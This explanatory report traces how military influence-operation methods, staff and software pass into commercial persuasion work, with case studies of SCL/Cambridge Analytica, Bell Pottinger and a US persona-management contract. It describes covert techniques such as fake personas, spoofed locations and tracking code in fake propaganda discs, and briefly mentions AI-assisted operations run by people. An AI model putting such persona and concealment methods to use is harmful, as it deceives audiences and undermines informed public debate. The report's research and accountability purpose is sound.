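# How state influence-operation tools move into commercial persuasion markets

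## What influence operations are, and how they reach private buyers

BlackCore is an Israeli company that sells influence operations. According to The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026), a research note from the University of Toronto, the company trained government employees in Angola, and the training included launching an actual operation under supervision.

An influence operation is an organised effort to change the beliefs or behaviour of a chosen group, often with the sponsor hidden. Armies and intelligence services have run such operations for generations. Over roughly the past decade, firms with intelligence, military or marketing backgrounds have also begun selling them for profit, according to EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project against Russian disinformation. This trade is called influence-for-hire. Here, migration means the movement of staff,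 methods, software or money from state influence work into private sale.

*The Influence-Cybercrime Nexus*, from the Israeli security research institute INSS, uses "influence operation" more narrowly, for attempts by authoritarian states to spread manipulated information. That would leave out democracies, private clients and operations that use only true statements, all of which turn up in the trade. VIGINUM, the French state agency that watches for foreign interference online, distinguishes an operation from a campaign. In its definitions, which the Académie de Grenoble reprints, an operation is a one-off use of websites and accounts for a tactical goal, and a campaign is a set of operations that serve a strategic one.

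Psychological operations are the military form of influence operation. Soldiers convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, motives and reasoning, and through these their behavior. The US armed forces renamed them "military information support operations" in 2010, partly to shed the old term's bad associations. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the old name.

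Target audience analysis is research into a group's motives, habits and social ties, done to find out what would change its behaviour. A fake persona, which vendors often call an "avatar", is an invented online identity run by an operator or by software. For example, in *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), Alethea, a firm that tracks online manipulation, describes more than 50 accounts on X with Western, mostly female names that posed as Israelis and as French voters. Each account posted once, and the posts came in bursts timed to the second. Alethea attributes the accounts with high confidence to Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation run by two companies.

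### How an army plans a campaign

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2014 US doctrine, *Military Information Support Operations*, is a public manual for the whole process of running an influence operation. Its seven phases can be grouped into five kinds of work and one approval step.

Planners begin by turning a commander's objective into a behavioural aim, which is something a particular group would do or stop doing. "Support the government" is too vague to plan around, but planners can work towards "report buried mines to this telephone number" and later count the reports. NATO's doctrine for information operations has the same emphasis, and its British edition calls this the "audience-centric approach". In the American system, the aim goes into a document called a programme, along with the themes to stress and avoid, the possible audiences, the source of funds and the rule on whether the United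 States will admit to being the author.

The planners then choose an audience and study it. For NATO, an audience is any person or group whose reading of events, and whose behaviour afterwards, could affect the outcome. American analysts ask whether anyone can influence each candidate group and whether doing so would help the objective. A group that is easy to persuade but has no power over the outcome is not worth targeting. The data come from classified intelligence and open sources, and the analysis continues throughout the operation.

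There is less agreement on what to look for inside the group. *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues, 2024), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, argues that age, sex and education alone predict behaviour poorly. It is also wary of personality profiling, the method Cambridge Analytica advertised, because observers tend to overrate character and underrate circumstances when they explain what people do. It acknowledges, however, research in which marketing built on personality data outperformed marketing without it. The report prefers a model based on capability, opportunity and motivation. In the case of the buried mines, an analyst would ask whether villagers can recognise a mine and know the number to call, whether they can call without the wrong neighbour overhearing, and whether they want to call. If the villagers' problem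 is being overheard, a poster that appeals to civic duty will not help.

Staff next build a "series", a set of messages and actions with a schedule and a mix of media. Each series has one objective and one audience. Before release, they test whether members of the audience understand and accept the argument. This pretest also gives them a baseline for tests after delivery.

The programme then needs approval, which normally comes from the Secretary of Defense after review by the Joint Staff and other departments. A commander with delegated authority must also approve each series before anyone produces it, and lawyers advise the commander throughout. The audience has to be foreign. When the same troops help civil authorities spread safety information after a disaster at home, the Joint Chiefs classify that as a different activity.

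Influence operations can deliver messages through radio, television, the internet, text messages, leaflets, loudspeakers or a conversation with a respected local figure. The military may use commercial vendors to design the material and local contractors to produce and distribute it.

Last, the staff measure the result. Military planners track both what the unit did (leaflets dropped, posts published), called a measure of performance, and what changed in the audience, called a measure of effectiveness. The two can differ widely. Alethea estimates that the Doppelgänger accounts and their amplifiers produced at least 150,000 quote-posts in three days of October 2026, while individual posts drew little genuine engagement.

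The effectiveness of influence operations is hard to establish, even with resources that few firms could match. The US task force in Afghanistan had a separate evaluation unit with social scientists, media analysts and cultural advisers. The Joint Chiefs present one of its campaigns, which tried to discredit the insurgents' messages, as a success because reports showed confusion in the ranks and many fighters left the battlefield. But their account does not compare these fighters with insurgents who never received the messages, and the fighters also faced military force and other pressures at the time. The Joint Chiefs warn that spontaneous events and rival messages also shape behaviour, and advise planners to combine intelligence, polling, focus groups and other evidence.

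A private client who receives a report on posts and views cannot easily tell whether anyone changed their mind, and the vendor has every reason to leave that unclear.

### What an advertising agency does, and what it does not

Advertising agencies do most of this too. They set an aim, divide the public into segments, study them, test copy, buy space and measure the response. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues illustrate the similarity with a marketing firm's digital campaign, but note that the firm can measure its results more easily because it can trace engagement through to sales. They think the closest civilian counterpart to military influence work is social marketing, which uses marketing to change behaviour for a public good such as health or road safety.

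Influence operations differ from advertising in their use of concealment and theft. An advertiser normally wants its name on the advertisement, since the name is a large part of what it is selling, while the sponsor of an influence operation often wants to stay hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that attributed their messages to invented journalists and a sham think tank. Advertising agencies do not ordinarily use fake personas, although undisclosed payments to online celebrities come fairly close. They also do not break into a rival's email and publish what they find, but EUvsDisinfo lists hacking and data leaks, along with fake social-media campaigns, among the services that influence-for-hire firms sell.

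Military practice falls on both sides of this line. NATO's psychological operations must use true information that an audience can attribute to NATO or to a consenting partner. American commanders, however, may acknowledge a message at once, later or never, if the approved programme allows it, so one army's official method already permits a hidden sponsor. The seven phases do not include the use of stolen material. States that use it generally do so through their intelligence services, which is one reason the background of a firm's founders matters.

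A private firm can copy the five pieces of work without the permission the army needs. The approval chain, the legal review and the rule about foreign audiences bind the army because it belongs to a state. A firm does not automatically become subject to them by hiring a former officer or using an army manual.

### What moves

Four things can pass from the state to a market: staff, methods, software and data, and contract money.

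Staff are the most obvious way these skills reach private buyers, and armies are still training people in them. Wasickanin (2026) reports in *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* that the first class under a revised programme graduated in April 2026, with members from the regular Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. Reservists and Guard members usually hold civilian jobs as well, so some of them bring these skills to civilian work without leaving the military.

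Private firms can learn military methods from published doctrine without hiring anyone from the military. The American doctrine is public, and the British government posted NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations* on its website before withdrawing it as out of date. Anyone can read how to run a target audience analysis, but doing one well is harder, which is probably why firms advertise their veterans rather than their knowledge of doctrine.

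Software and data are easier to trace because code and files can be compared. The important kind of software is persona management software, which creates many fake personas and lets a few operators run them. The data may be profiles of a population that were compiled for a state client and are then useful to the next client.

When a government pays a firm to hire analysts, build tools and gain experience, the firm can sell the resulting capacity elsewhere, and nothing in the product shows who funded it. State ties can also be institutional. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) discusses GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. Internal documents, which the *New York Times* reported on in August 2025, revealed extensive AI-assisted operations against Western social media. GoLaxy's work still served the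 Chinese state, so the case is better evidence of outsourcing than of tools moving into commercial markets.

Persuasion methods also move from business to the military. In the 2007 RAND Corporation study *Applying Madison Avenue Principles and Recent Operational Experience to Counterinsurgency*, Helmus, Paul and Glenn advised the US military to borrow segmentation, branding and the monitoring of customer satisfaction from business. They also suggested giving blogging tools to local government employees and soldiers, much as companies enlist fans and staff to speak for a product. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues expect off-the-shelf civilian AI tools to pass into military use as well.

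Personal data also flow in this direction. *Camouflage for the Digital Domain* (Bay, Batrla and Twetman, 2020) describes how the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* bought location data from commercial brokers and used them to identify people who worked at or visited the country's security police, armed forces and signals intelligence agency. The newspaper tracked their phones to work by day and home at night. A hostile intelligence service could have bought the same data. The INSS researchers also find that criminals often provide the technical infrastructure for state influence operations.

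### Three kinds of evidence

Because tools pass back and forth, a resemblance between a firm's product and a military technique proves little. A consultancy that segments voters may have learned to do so from an army, or from a soap company. A claim of migration needs evidence on three points:

1. State origin. A state body developed, used or paid for the thing in question before the firm sold it. Contracts, service records and official manuals can show this.
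2. Carry-over. Something identifiable passed to the firm: a named person, a piece of code, a dataset, a training course, a payment. Similar style is weak evidence.
3. Private sale. A private firm sold it to a client. The client may be a politician, a company or another government. Invoices, contracts and court records are strong evidence; a sales pitch shows only what the firm wanted a buyer to believe.

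Evidence of a sale sometimes comes from unexpected sources, such as an employee's LinkedIn profile. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Mind Farce*, about a network of accounts that Meta had suspended, reproduces the profile of an employee of the firm Mind Force, who named the government of Angola as the client. More often the client is unknown. In June 2026 VIGINUM identified 48 suspect Facebook accounts that amplified Angolan government material, but it could not identify the sponsors, as Maka Angola's *Uíge* (2026) notes.

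Investigators' wording matters for the same reason. According to the French institute IRIS (2026), VIGINUM judged that an operation against the French municipal elections of March 2026 might share characteristics with BlackCore's activity. That is weaker than a finding that BlackCore carried out the operation. A firm's boasts, an investigator's allegations and facts established by a court or a document are different grades of evidence, and a single case often contains all of them.

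### Where a government can step in

An export control is a law that requires a state licence before listed goods, software, knowledge or services go abroad. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The seller must apply before the transfer, and officials can refuse. The control does not cover domestic sales or unlisted items, and it generally does not cover published knowledge, such as a method in a public manual. Trade restrictions do seem to affect firms. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*, reports that consultants for companies selling commercial spyware, software that secretly takes data from a person's phone or computer, have tried to get such restrictions reversed.

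A procurement condition is a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract. It applies when the state awards or renews the contract, while public money is still building the firm's capacity. A ministry could, for example, require an influence contractor to disclose its other clients, or forbid it to reuse software built with public money. Such a condition can cover sales at home and abroad without a list of forbidden items. However, it binds only firms that want government business, so it does not affect a former officer who sets up on his own and never bids for a contract.

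## SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica

SCL Group, originally Strategic Communication Laboratories, was a London company that studied audiences for armed forces and ran election campaigns around the world. It sold political work in the United States under the brand Cambridge Analytica. Both shut down in the spring of 2018, after newspapers reported that the company had used a personality quiz to obtain data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

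People, reputation and a research institute passed from SCL Group's defence work into its political work. This partly supports the many accounts of the affair that describe a weapon of psychological warfare aimed at voters. But the technique Cambridge Analytica sold to American campaigns was mostly different from those used in the defence work, and nobody has shown that it swung an election.

### From advertising to defence contracts

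Nigel Oakes, who co-founded SCL, started in events and marketing rather than the army. The business's starting date depends on which company is counted. Powerbase's *Nigel Oakes* quotes an advertising trade magazine that dated his firm Harrington Oakes to 1989 and reported that it first traded as Behavioural Dynamics and sold a psychological approach to communication. Other accounts date SCL to 1990 or 1993, but the company registered under the name Strategic Communication Laboratories only in 2005. Oakes also founded the Behavioural Dynamics Institute, the research arm whose method SCL sold.

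Reports of SCL's election work go back to Indonesia in 1999, almost a decade before the earliest British contract on the government's list. Emma Briant, a British academic who had interviewed SCL's senior figures for years, mentions them in openDemocracy's *As Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections shut down, SCL Group's defence work*. The DCMS Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, which concluded a Commons inquiry in 2019, lists 28 countries where SCL's companies worked on elections or referendums. The 2010 campaign in St Kitts and Nevis included a sting in which an undercover operative posed as a property investor and offered the opposition leader a bribe.

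Oakes sold ideas from commercial psychology to both politicians and militaries, so the method did not strictly originate in the military and then spread to politics. His work for militaries later became a selling point.

The British contracts were small, and official accounts of them conflict. Bella Caledonia's *SCL and the Phantom Contract* (2018) describes a freedom of information reply in which the Ministry of Defence disclosed £40,000 for training in 2010–11 and £150,000 for target audience analysis in 2014–15. In March 2018 a Downing Street spokesperson named one Ministry of Defence contract from 2014–15, a Home Office contract from 2009 and a Foreign Office contract from 2008–09, but did not mention the training contract. The Ministry of Defence (2018) then told MPs that its two contracts had ended in February 2010 and July 2014.

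Under the larger contract, Project Duco, the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory paid SCL to assess what target audience analysis could add to government communications, according to LittleSis' *Contractee of Defence Science and Technology Laboratory UK (DSTL)*, which cites Guardian reporting.

SCL's training of a British psychological operations group seems to have brought the company more prestige than money. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Parent Worked For Ministry Of Defence* describes a letter of 11 January 2012 about the training. MPs wrote that the Ministry of Defence's endorsement showed that SCL had received classified information about operations in Helmand, Afghanistan. Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, told them that SCL had "secret clearance".

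The Ministry of Defence confirmed that SCL's British premises held clearance for confidential material, a grade below secret, from 2008 to 2013. A foreign government had requested the clearance for work in which Britain had no part. Cambridge Analytica's website claimed that the ministry had approved its methodology. When an MP asked the ministry about contacts over that statement, it replied that it did not hold the information centrally, which neither confirms nor denies the claim.

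SCL also had American and NATO customers. Briant writes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed methods with the Behavioural Dynamics Institute during the "war on terror". The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the State Department had given SCL a contract worth about $500,000. Canada paid C$1 million for a course at NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, where trainers taught the institute's method. Researchers at the centre later doubted the value of personality profiling.

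The share of SCL's income that came from defence is not public, but the known sums suggest that political work came to bring in more than defence. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign alone reported in US campaign filings that it paid Cambridge Analytica about $5.9 million, some twenty times the value of the two Ministry of Defence contracts. Defence contracts with other governments would narrow the gap by an unknown amount, because most have no published price.

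### How target audience analysis works

Oakes lectured at the US State Department in January 2012. The summary of the Behavioural Dynamics Institute's *Nigel Oakes Lecture at CSCC, Department of State* lists four mistakes he thought campaign designers commonly make. They try to change attitudes instead of behaviour, aim at individuals or audience segments instead of groups, broadcast messages instead of using motives people already have, and rely on surveys to find out what the audience is like.

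If a commander wanted young men in a district to stop laying roadside bombs, an analyst following Oakes would start with the act itself and ask who lays the bombs and with whom, who pays them, whose respect they earn, and whether a cousin or a mosque elder could stop them. A pollster would instead ask the young men whether they support the insurgents, and an advertiser would design a poster against bombing.

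The analyst might find that most of these men dislike the insurgents but need the money, or that they follow one older relative. A survey of attitudes would have missed both reasons. The remedy is paid work at the right time of year in the first case and a conversation with the relative in the second. Neither remedy requires a poster or a change in anyone's opinion of the government.

That kind of research is slow and local. Steve Tatham, a British naval officer who became the method's best-known advocate, ranked its versions in *Using Target Audience Analysis to Aid Strategic Level Decisionmaking* (Tatham, 2015). He ranked fieldwork first if it was done inside the country, in the local language, and followed a tested procedure for diagnosing why people behave as they do. Local research without such a procedure, which mostly records attitudes, came second. Desk research from open sources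 and the internet came last.

Rowland and Tatham, in an earlier paper, treated the analysis together with measures of effectiveness.

In *Crucial Questions about TAA*, Van den Berg and Wein (2013), writing from inside the institute, described much confusion in the field over how to define TAA. They also acknowledged a tension between accuracy and usefulness, since a client wants an answer in time to act on it.

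Tatham, who was selling training in the method at the time, claimed that DARPA, the Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and the British defence laboratory had all "verified and validated" it. Project Duco, the one British assessment with a known price, examined how the method could contribute to government communications, which is a less demanding test than whether it changes behaviour.

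### The quiz, the profiles and the scores

Cambridge Analytica's best-known data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. He built a Facebook app, thisisyourdigitallife, that gave people a personality quiz and asked for access to their Facebook data. The fullest official account of what followed comes from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Elizabeth Denham, then the commissioner, closed the investigation with a letter to MPs, published with a long technical annex (ICO, 2020).

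About 300,000 people used the app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about a user's friends, unless those friends had restricted it. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on up to 87 million people worldwide, or about 290 for each user.

The quiz gave Kogan personality scores for people whose Facebook "likes" he could also see. A model could learn from this data which likes tend to go with which traits, then use a friend's likes to estimate their traits even if they had never seen the quiz.

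Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research, mainly to do this work for SCL, and the two firms signed a contract on or around 4 June 2014. Facebook had reduced the data apps could collect that April, and it rejected Kogan's request to keep the wider access after May 2015. But it left his app running through the grace period, so the app kept collecting data.

Global Science Research first delivered data on 2.1 million voters, in four batches in autumn 2014. The data eventually covered about 30 million registered American voters. The 30 million figure is the relevant one for the elections, because most of the 87 million Facebook users were not on an American voter roll that SCL had paid to match.

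SCL had already compiled a database of Americans from voter files and purchased consumer records. Staff matched the Facebook data to it by name, date of birth and location. A matched record held a person's name, address and voter number, with scores for how often they voted, which party they probably favoured and their likely personality. Machine-learning software then added more predicted scores, some of them based on likes for pages such as "the Bible", "National Rifle Association" and "Re-elect President Obama in 2012". Analysts used the scores to find clusters of similar people whom a campaign could target with advertisements.

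AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked closely with SCL, built campaign software called Ripon for the 2014 midterm elections and placed online advertisements, including on Facebook. The ICO suspected that some of the data helped campaigns in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine whether a particular piece of Kogan's data was used in a particular part of any campaign.

The US Senate Intelligence Committee did not settle the question either. It reported in 2020 that it could not obtain the companies' communications because British authorities had seized them. Denham told MPs at a hearing that the senators had never asked her office for the evidence.

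### What carried over and what was new

| | SCL's target audience analysis | Cambridge Analytica's voter scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would change this group's behaviour? | How will this person probably vote, and what might appeal to them? |
| Unit | A group with shared norms and leaders | An individual, then clusters of similar individuals |
| Evidence | Fieldwork in the local language | Voter files, consumer records, Facebook likes, online surveys |
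| Result | Advice on what to do, which may not involve a message | Scores on named voters, for aiming advertisements |

As described, the voter scoring breaks most of Oakes's rules. It works on individuals, sorts them into segments, trains its models on surveys and is used for advertising. Brittany Kaiser, Cambridge Analytica's former business development manager, told MPs that target audience analysis uses "a lot less data" than the targeting her company did in the United States. The personality modelling came from university research on Facebook likes, and large American campaigns were already familiar with the data-matching.

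Two people who knew the companies well described a closer link. Kaiser told an audience in 2016 that the firm did defence and counter-terrorism work with "this exact same similar methodology" and had then decided to build a database for politics. Oakes, referring to the institute's research, told Briant that "without this [Alexander Nix] couldn't do any of that!" Both remarks are evidence of a shared research base. But Kaiser's job was to win clients, and Oakes was claiming credit for a subsidiary's success, so neither remark is reliable evidence of how much of the method the Americans received.

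The evidence that SCL carried military methods into politics is stronger outside the United States. In 2013, a year before Kogan signed his contract, Van den Berg and Wein of the institute wrote that it helped SCL to design field research for "militaries, NGOs or political parties". If SCL used something like the military method on voters anywhere, it was probably in the countries on the MPs' list, where it could not buy hundreds of facts about each citizen and had to send people to interview them.

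### Where the people came from and went

SCL and Cambridge Analytica openly shared staff. Kaiser testified that most of their employees had two business cards and two email addresses. She also said that, until a rebranding, she did not believe their databases were separate.

Tatham had commanded 15 (UK) Psychological Operations Group, the British military's specialist unit. He then became director of operations at IOTA Global, an SCL group company, and worked under contract as the target audience analysis expert at NATO's Riga centre, according to an author's note on AbeBooks. IOTA Global used Canadian government money to train officials in eastern Europe to counter Russian propaganda.

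Briant writes that she has no reason to suspect Tatham of political work. In March 2017 he told contacts by email that SCL Defence was "a completely separate company to Cambridge Analytica". A year later, after The Times had reported on the training, his firm, Influence Options, withdrew from all work with SCL. Briant reasonably asks why he needed to leave if the companies were so separate.

Others made similar moves. Lee Rowland, Tatham's co-author, was a Royal Marine and then an experimental psychologist before directing the Behavioural Dynamics Institute. Sam Patten had worked in Iraq for the International Republican Institute, an American body that supports political parties abroad. SCL trained him in England and Canada, and he then wrote messages for early American trials of personality targeting.

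Patten also helped run SCL's campaign in Nigeria, where the Israeli group later known as Team Jorge was active in the same election. Christopher Wylie, a former employee turned whistleblower, said the Nigerian work included a video with real footage of killings, made to frighten voters.

People from SCL and Cambridge Analytica carried on after the companies failed. Insiders had formed Emerdata in August 2017, and its directors included two daughters of the American financier Robert Mercer. MPs worried that Emerdata would continue Cambridge Analytica's work under another name, although it spent much of its money winding up the old companies. Oakes kept SCL Insight, which he had separated from the group in 2017 and which was still trading in 2019.

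The defence method survived at Emic, a firm run by Gaby van den Berg, who had co-written the institute's 2013 guide. In October 2020 the Ottawa Citizen reported that the Canadian armed forces had spent more than C$1 million to have Emic train their public affairs officers in a version of SCL's approach.

The political side also had a successor, Data Propria. Matt Oczkowski, Cambridge Analytica's head of product, took several colleagues there, and the Associated Press reported in June 2018 that the new firm was working for the Republican National Committee. Brad Parscale, who had run Trump's digital campaign and later took a contract with Israel, had a stake in Data Propria's parent company.

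### Was the method an export-controlled weapon?

In an April 2018 transcript published by the UK Parliament, Kaiser said she had found documents in which Oakes stated that the British government used to control exports of SCL's target audience analysis methodology. She said this meant that officials considered it a weapon, "weapons grade communications tactics", and that SCL had to tell the government before using it abroad. She understood that the designation had ended in 2015.

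Kaiser's knowledge was second-hand, based on Oakes's documents and what he had told her. When an MP asked what an export designation was, she replied that she did not know the complexities. Briant quoted the claim and called for a review of how the restriction had come to be lifted. The MPs repeated the claim in their final report, attributing it to Kaiser and citing only her testimony.

No export licence has come to light. The Ministry of Defence's replies to MPs' questions about SCL cover contracts, security clearance and meetings. They do not mention a licence, but the MPs did not ask about exports.

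Kaiser's inference is also weaker than it sounds. States control the export of many ordinary dual-use goods, such as some machine tools and encryption products, so an export control would not make the method a weapon. It also would not have protected British voters, because export controls apply to what leaves the country. The committee's chair suggested to Kaiser that the firm would once have had to inform the authorities before using the techniques inside the UK, and she agreed that Oakes had told her so, but an export control would not impose that requirement.

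A more mundane possibility is that SCL held a licence for a particular foreign job, perhaps training another country's forces, and let it expire. Kaiser thought the designation had to be renewed every year or every few years, and that nobody had renewed it in 2015. Licences lapse in this way, but entries on a control list do not. The explanation is a guess, and only the documents Kaiser described could confirm it.

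By then much of the method was public in any case. The institute's staff had published on it, and the US Army War College publicly released Tatham's monograph in August 2015.

### Did it persuade anyone?

The ICO saw no sign that SCL had proprietary technology. SCL's analysts mostly used free, widely available data-science software. They tried different models and kept the one that predicted best, which is ordinary practice. The models had some success at predicting the traits of people in the training data, but Denham thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone new. Internal messages show that staff also doubted the results and worried about the gap between what their leaders told the public and what the company could do.

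The company also exaggerated how much data it had. It advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. The ICO recovered an incomplete inventory from September 2015 that listed about 50 data points per person from voter files, 500 and 3,000 from two sets of consumer records, 570 from Facebook likes and 10 from personality inventories. Someone who appeared in all of those files would have had about 4,100, and the Facebook and personality files covered only 30 million people.

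Even good data would not guarantee persuasion. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American campaigns, in which researchers randomly chose which voters a campaign would contact. In general elections, contact had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people chose. Contact made months before the vote did have effects, but they faded. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about online advertising.

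A second group, led by Alexander Coppock, tested campaign advertisements during the 2016 race in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little between kinds of viewer. The second result is a bigger problem for Cambridge Analytica, because targeting helps only if people respond differently.

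Its defenders can point to a 2017 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who matched Facebook advertisements to users' personalities, inferred from their likes. Matched advertisements for a beauty product drew about 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched ones. But the comparison rested on some 390 purchases from around three million people, and critics noted that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each advertisement, so the groups were not strictly comparable. It is also harder to change how people vote for president than which cosmetics they buy.

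None of this clears the company entirely. Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in rare cases where a campaign had put unusual effort into identifying persuadable voters, which Cambridge Analytica claimed to do. Campaigns may also target people to discourage them from voting, an effect that the experiments on candidate choice do not measure. Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that a database from Trump's 2016 campaign marked 3.5 million Black Americans for "deterrence", apparently meaning that the campaign hoped they would stay at home.

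Parscale said in 2017 that he had not used the firm's personality profiles because he did not think they worked. But the ICO recovered evidence suggesting that staff had applied similar models to Republican National Committee data.

The evidence on the Brexit referendum is even thinner. The ICO found that SCL and Cambridge Analytica did no more than make early enquiries with data from the UK Independence Party. Kaiser said that this work was worth £41,500 and that nobody paid for it. The data Kogan passed to SCL could not have helped, because it concerned American voters. Some newspapers took the ICO's letter as a full acquittal. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that Denham was answering specific questions from MPs, and that informed critics had never alleged a connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns.

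### What regulators and ministries did

The penalties were mainly for misusing data. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum the law then allowed, and Facebook paid in November 2019 after dropping its appeal. SCL Elections pleaded guilty to ignoring an order to give David Carroll, an American academic, the data it held on him. The MPs put the fine at £15,000, with £6,000 in costs, while the ICO's letter gives £18,000. The ICO would have fined Cambridge Analytica substantially for breaching data protection law, but the company was insolvent by then.

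In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission objected to Facebook's sharing of friends' data, and Facebook promised to obtain users' consent. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the resulting order. Kogan and Nix settled with the commission and had to delete the data they held. That December the commission ruled that Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, had deceived the quiz-takers by telling them that the app would not collect their names.

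Only one sanction, made under company law, dealt with the influence business itself. The Insolvency Service concluded that Nix had let his companies market bribery stings, honey traps, anonymous smears and campaigns to discourage voting. He accepted a seven-year ban from running a British company, starting in October 2020. Offering the services was sufficient grounds for the ban, so the authorities did not need to prove that any client had bought them.

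Defence contracting changed much less. The MPs recommended independent audits of such companies, a public record of their campaigns and barriers to stop a firm working on sensitive government projects while also serving clients whose aims might undermine them. Briant wanted agencies like DARPA to use their contracts to gain more control over how the work was later used. In the Cabinet Office's *Government Departments* (2018), a minister told MPs that he knew of no current contract with SCL. But SCL's last known British defence contract had ended four years earlier, so the lack of a current one is not evidence of a change of policy.

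Oakes told Briant that governments had already put some pressure on SCL. He said that "the defence people can't be seen to be getting involved in politics" and that the State Department got very upset about it, so the companies had drawn "strong lines" between them. This separation let the group keep its defence customers while Cambridge Analytica went on selling to politicians.

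## Bell Pottinger, HBGary Federal and TigerSwan

Other firms with defence customers besides SCL also offered influence work to private clients. Bell Pottinger, HBGary Federal and TigerSwan all worked for the American military or security agencies, or were set up to do so. Only TigerSwan, which ran security for an oil pipeline, clearly brought military methods to a paying private client. The Pentagon hired Bell Pottinger, a public-relations firm, for skills the firm already had, and HBGary Federal apparently never found a buyer for its proposals.

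### Bell Pottinger

Tim Bell, who made his name polishing Margaret Thatcher's image, co-founded the London firm Bell Pottinger. The firm began working in Iraq in March 2004, when the occupation government gave it a $5.8 million contract to promote elections. Officials had tried to promote the elections themselves and failed, according to the former British soldier who led the panel that chose the firm from three bidders.

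Much larger contracts followed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Fake news and false flags* (2016) traced $540 million in transactions between the Pentagon and the firm from May 2007 to December 2011, for information and psychological operations. Bell said most of it covered production and distribution, and put the firm's fees at around £15 million a year, or roughly £70 million over the period. Fake terrorist propaganda was only one of the firm's products, though Snopes (2016) noted that some news stories implied it accounted for the whole sum.

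Martin Wells, a video editor who joined in 2006, described three kinds of product to the Bureau:

- Television commercials that showed al Qaeda in a bad light.
- News items that looked like the work of Arabic television. Crews filmed the aftermath of bombings in low definition, and editors added an Arabic voice-over and sent the result to stations across the region.
- Fake al Qaeda films on CDs, which US marines dropped in houses during raids. The discs held code that reported the internet address of any computer that played them, so officers could see where copies travelled. Wells said that some turned up in Iran, Syria and the United States.

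The contracts are well documented, but the claim that the CDs were tracked rests mainly on Wells's account. The Pentagon confirmed that Bell Pottinger had worked for two of its task forces and that some of the material did not name its source. It insisted that everything one of the task forces released was "truthful" and would not discuss intelligence methods. Bell called the tracking "perfectly possible" but said he had not known of it, and the unit's key staff reportedly deny it. Wells left after less than two years, so he could not have seen most of the work the $540 million paid for.

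The Pentagon had practical and legal reasons to hire contractors. Glen Segell, who worked in an information operations task force in Iraq in 2006, told the Bureau that the military lacked the expertise. He has also written that American law barred the government from aiming propaganda at Americans, and that they could in theory have seen material made for Iraq. So it was legally prudent to leave some of the work to contractors.

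Several years later, Bell Pottinger ran a campaign in South Africa for Oakbay Capital, a Gupta family company. The Guptas were close to President Jacob Zuma. The opposition Democratic Alliance complained to the PRCA, the British public-relations trade body, that the firm had exploited racial divisions on the family's behalf. According to *Bell Pottinger*, Tobacco Tactics' profile of the firm, the complaint concerned efforts to stir up anger about "white monopoly capital" and "economic apartheid".

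In its disciplinary decision, the PRCA (2017) found that the campaign was likely to inflame racial discord and appeared to have done so. Bell Pottinger replied that the offending material was one part of a large, mainly corporate and financial programme. But its chief executive had already apologised for an "inappropriate and offensive" social media campaign, and the firm had dismissed the partner in charge. On 4 September 2017 the PRCA expelled Bell Pottinger for at least five years.

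Expulsion from the PRCA had no legal force, and the trade body's director general told The Independent that Bell Pottinger could still take on new clients. But the scandal drove clients away, and the firm went into administration later that month. Because its business depended on its reputation, the PRCA could seriously harm it without having the power to close it.

The South African case meets only the third part of the migration test, private sale. Bell Pottinger learned its skills in commercial public relations and sold them to the military. Its Iraq unit closed in 2011, a management buyout followed in 2012, and nobody has named a person, program or dataset that passed from the Iraq work to the Oakbay work. The Pentagon's fees may have strengthened the company that the Guptas later hired, but the buyout makes that hard to trace.

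### HBGary Federal and the persona contract

In June 2010 the contracting office at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, home of US Central Command, asked vendors about persona-management software. Its public notice, *Online Persona Management Service* (Department of the Air Force, 2010), described 50 user licences with 10 fake personas each.

Each persona needed a background, a history and an online presence that fitted its supposed country. Operators would work inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the system would delete after each session along with any malicious software it had picked up. A fixed internet address would make a persona look like the same person over time, and anonymously rented servers would make its posts appear to come from a chosen region. Operators who were only watching websites would use a different address every day. The program would also display local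 information, such as weather and news, for the persona's claimed home.

Central Command told Raw Story (2011) that the firm Ntrepid had won the $2.76 million contract. If the final order matched the notice, that was about $5,500 per persona, including servers. Ntrepid also sold Anonymizer, a popular tool for hiding one's identity online, and the Air Force had asked for several Anonymizer products by name, or their equivalents. Much of the military system was therefore adapted from a commercial privacy service.

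The Washington Times (2011) reported that troops used the personas to enter extremist groups online and sometimes to spread disinformation there. A Central Command spokesman said the programme avoided American audiences and sites owned by American companies. Researchers later described in Lawfare a covert pro-American network of fake personas on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram, but they could not firmly connect it to the command.

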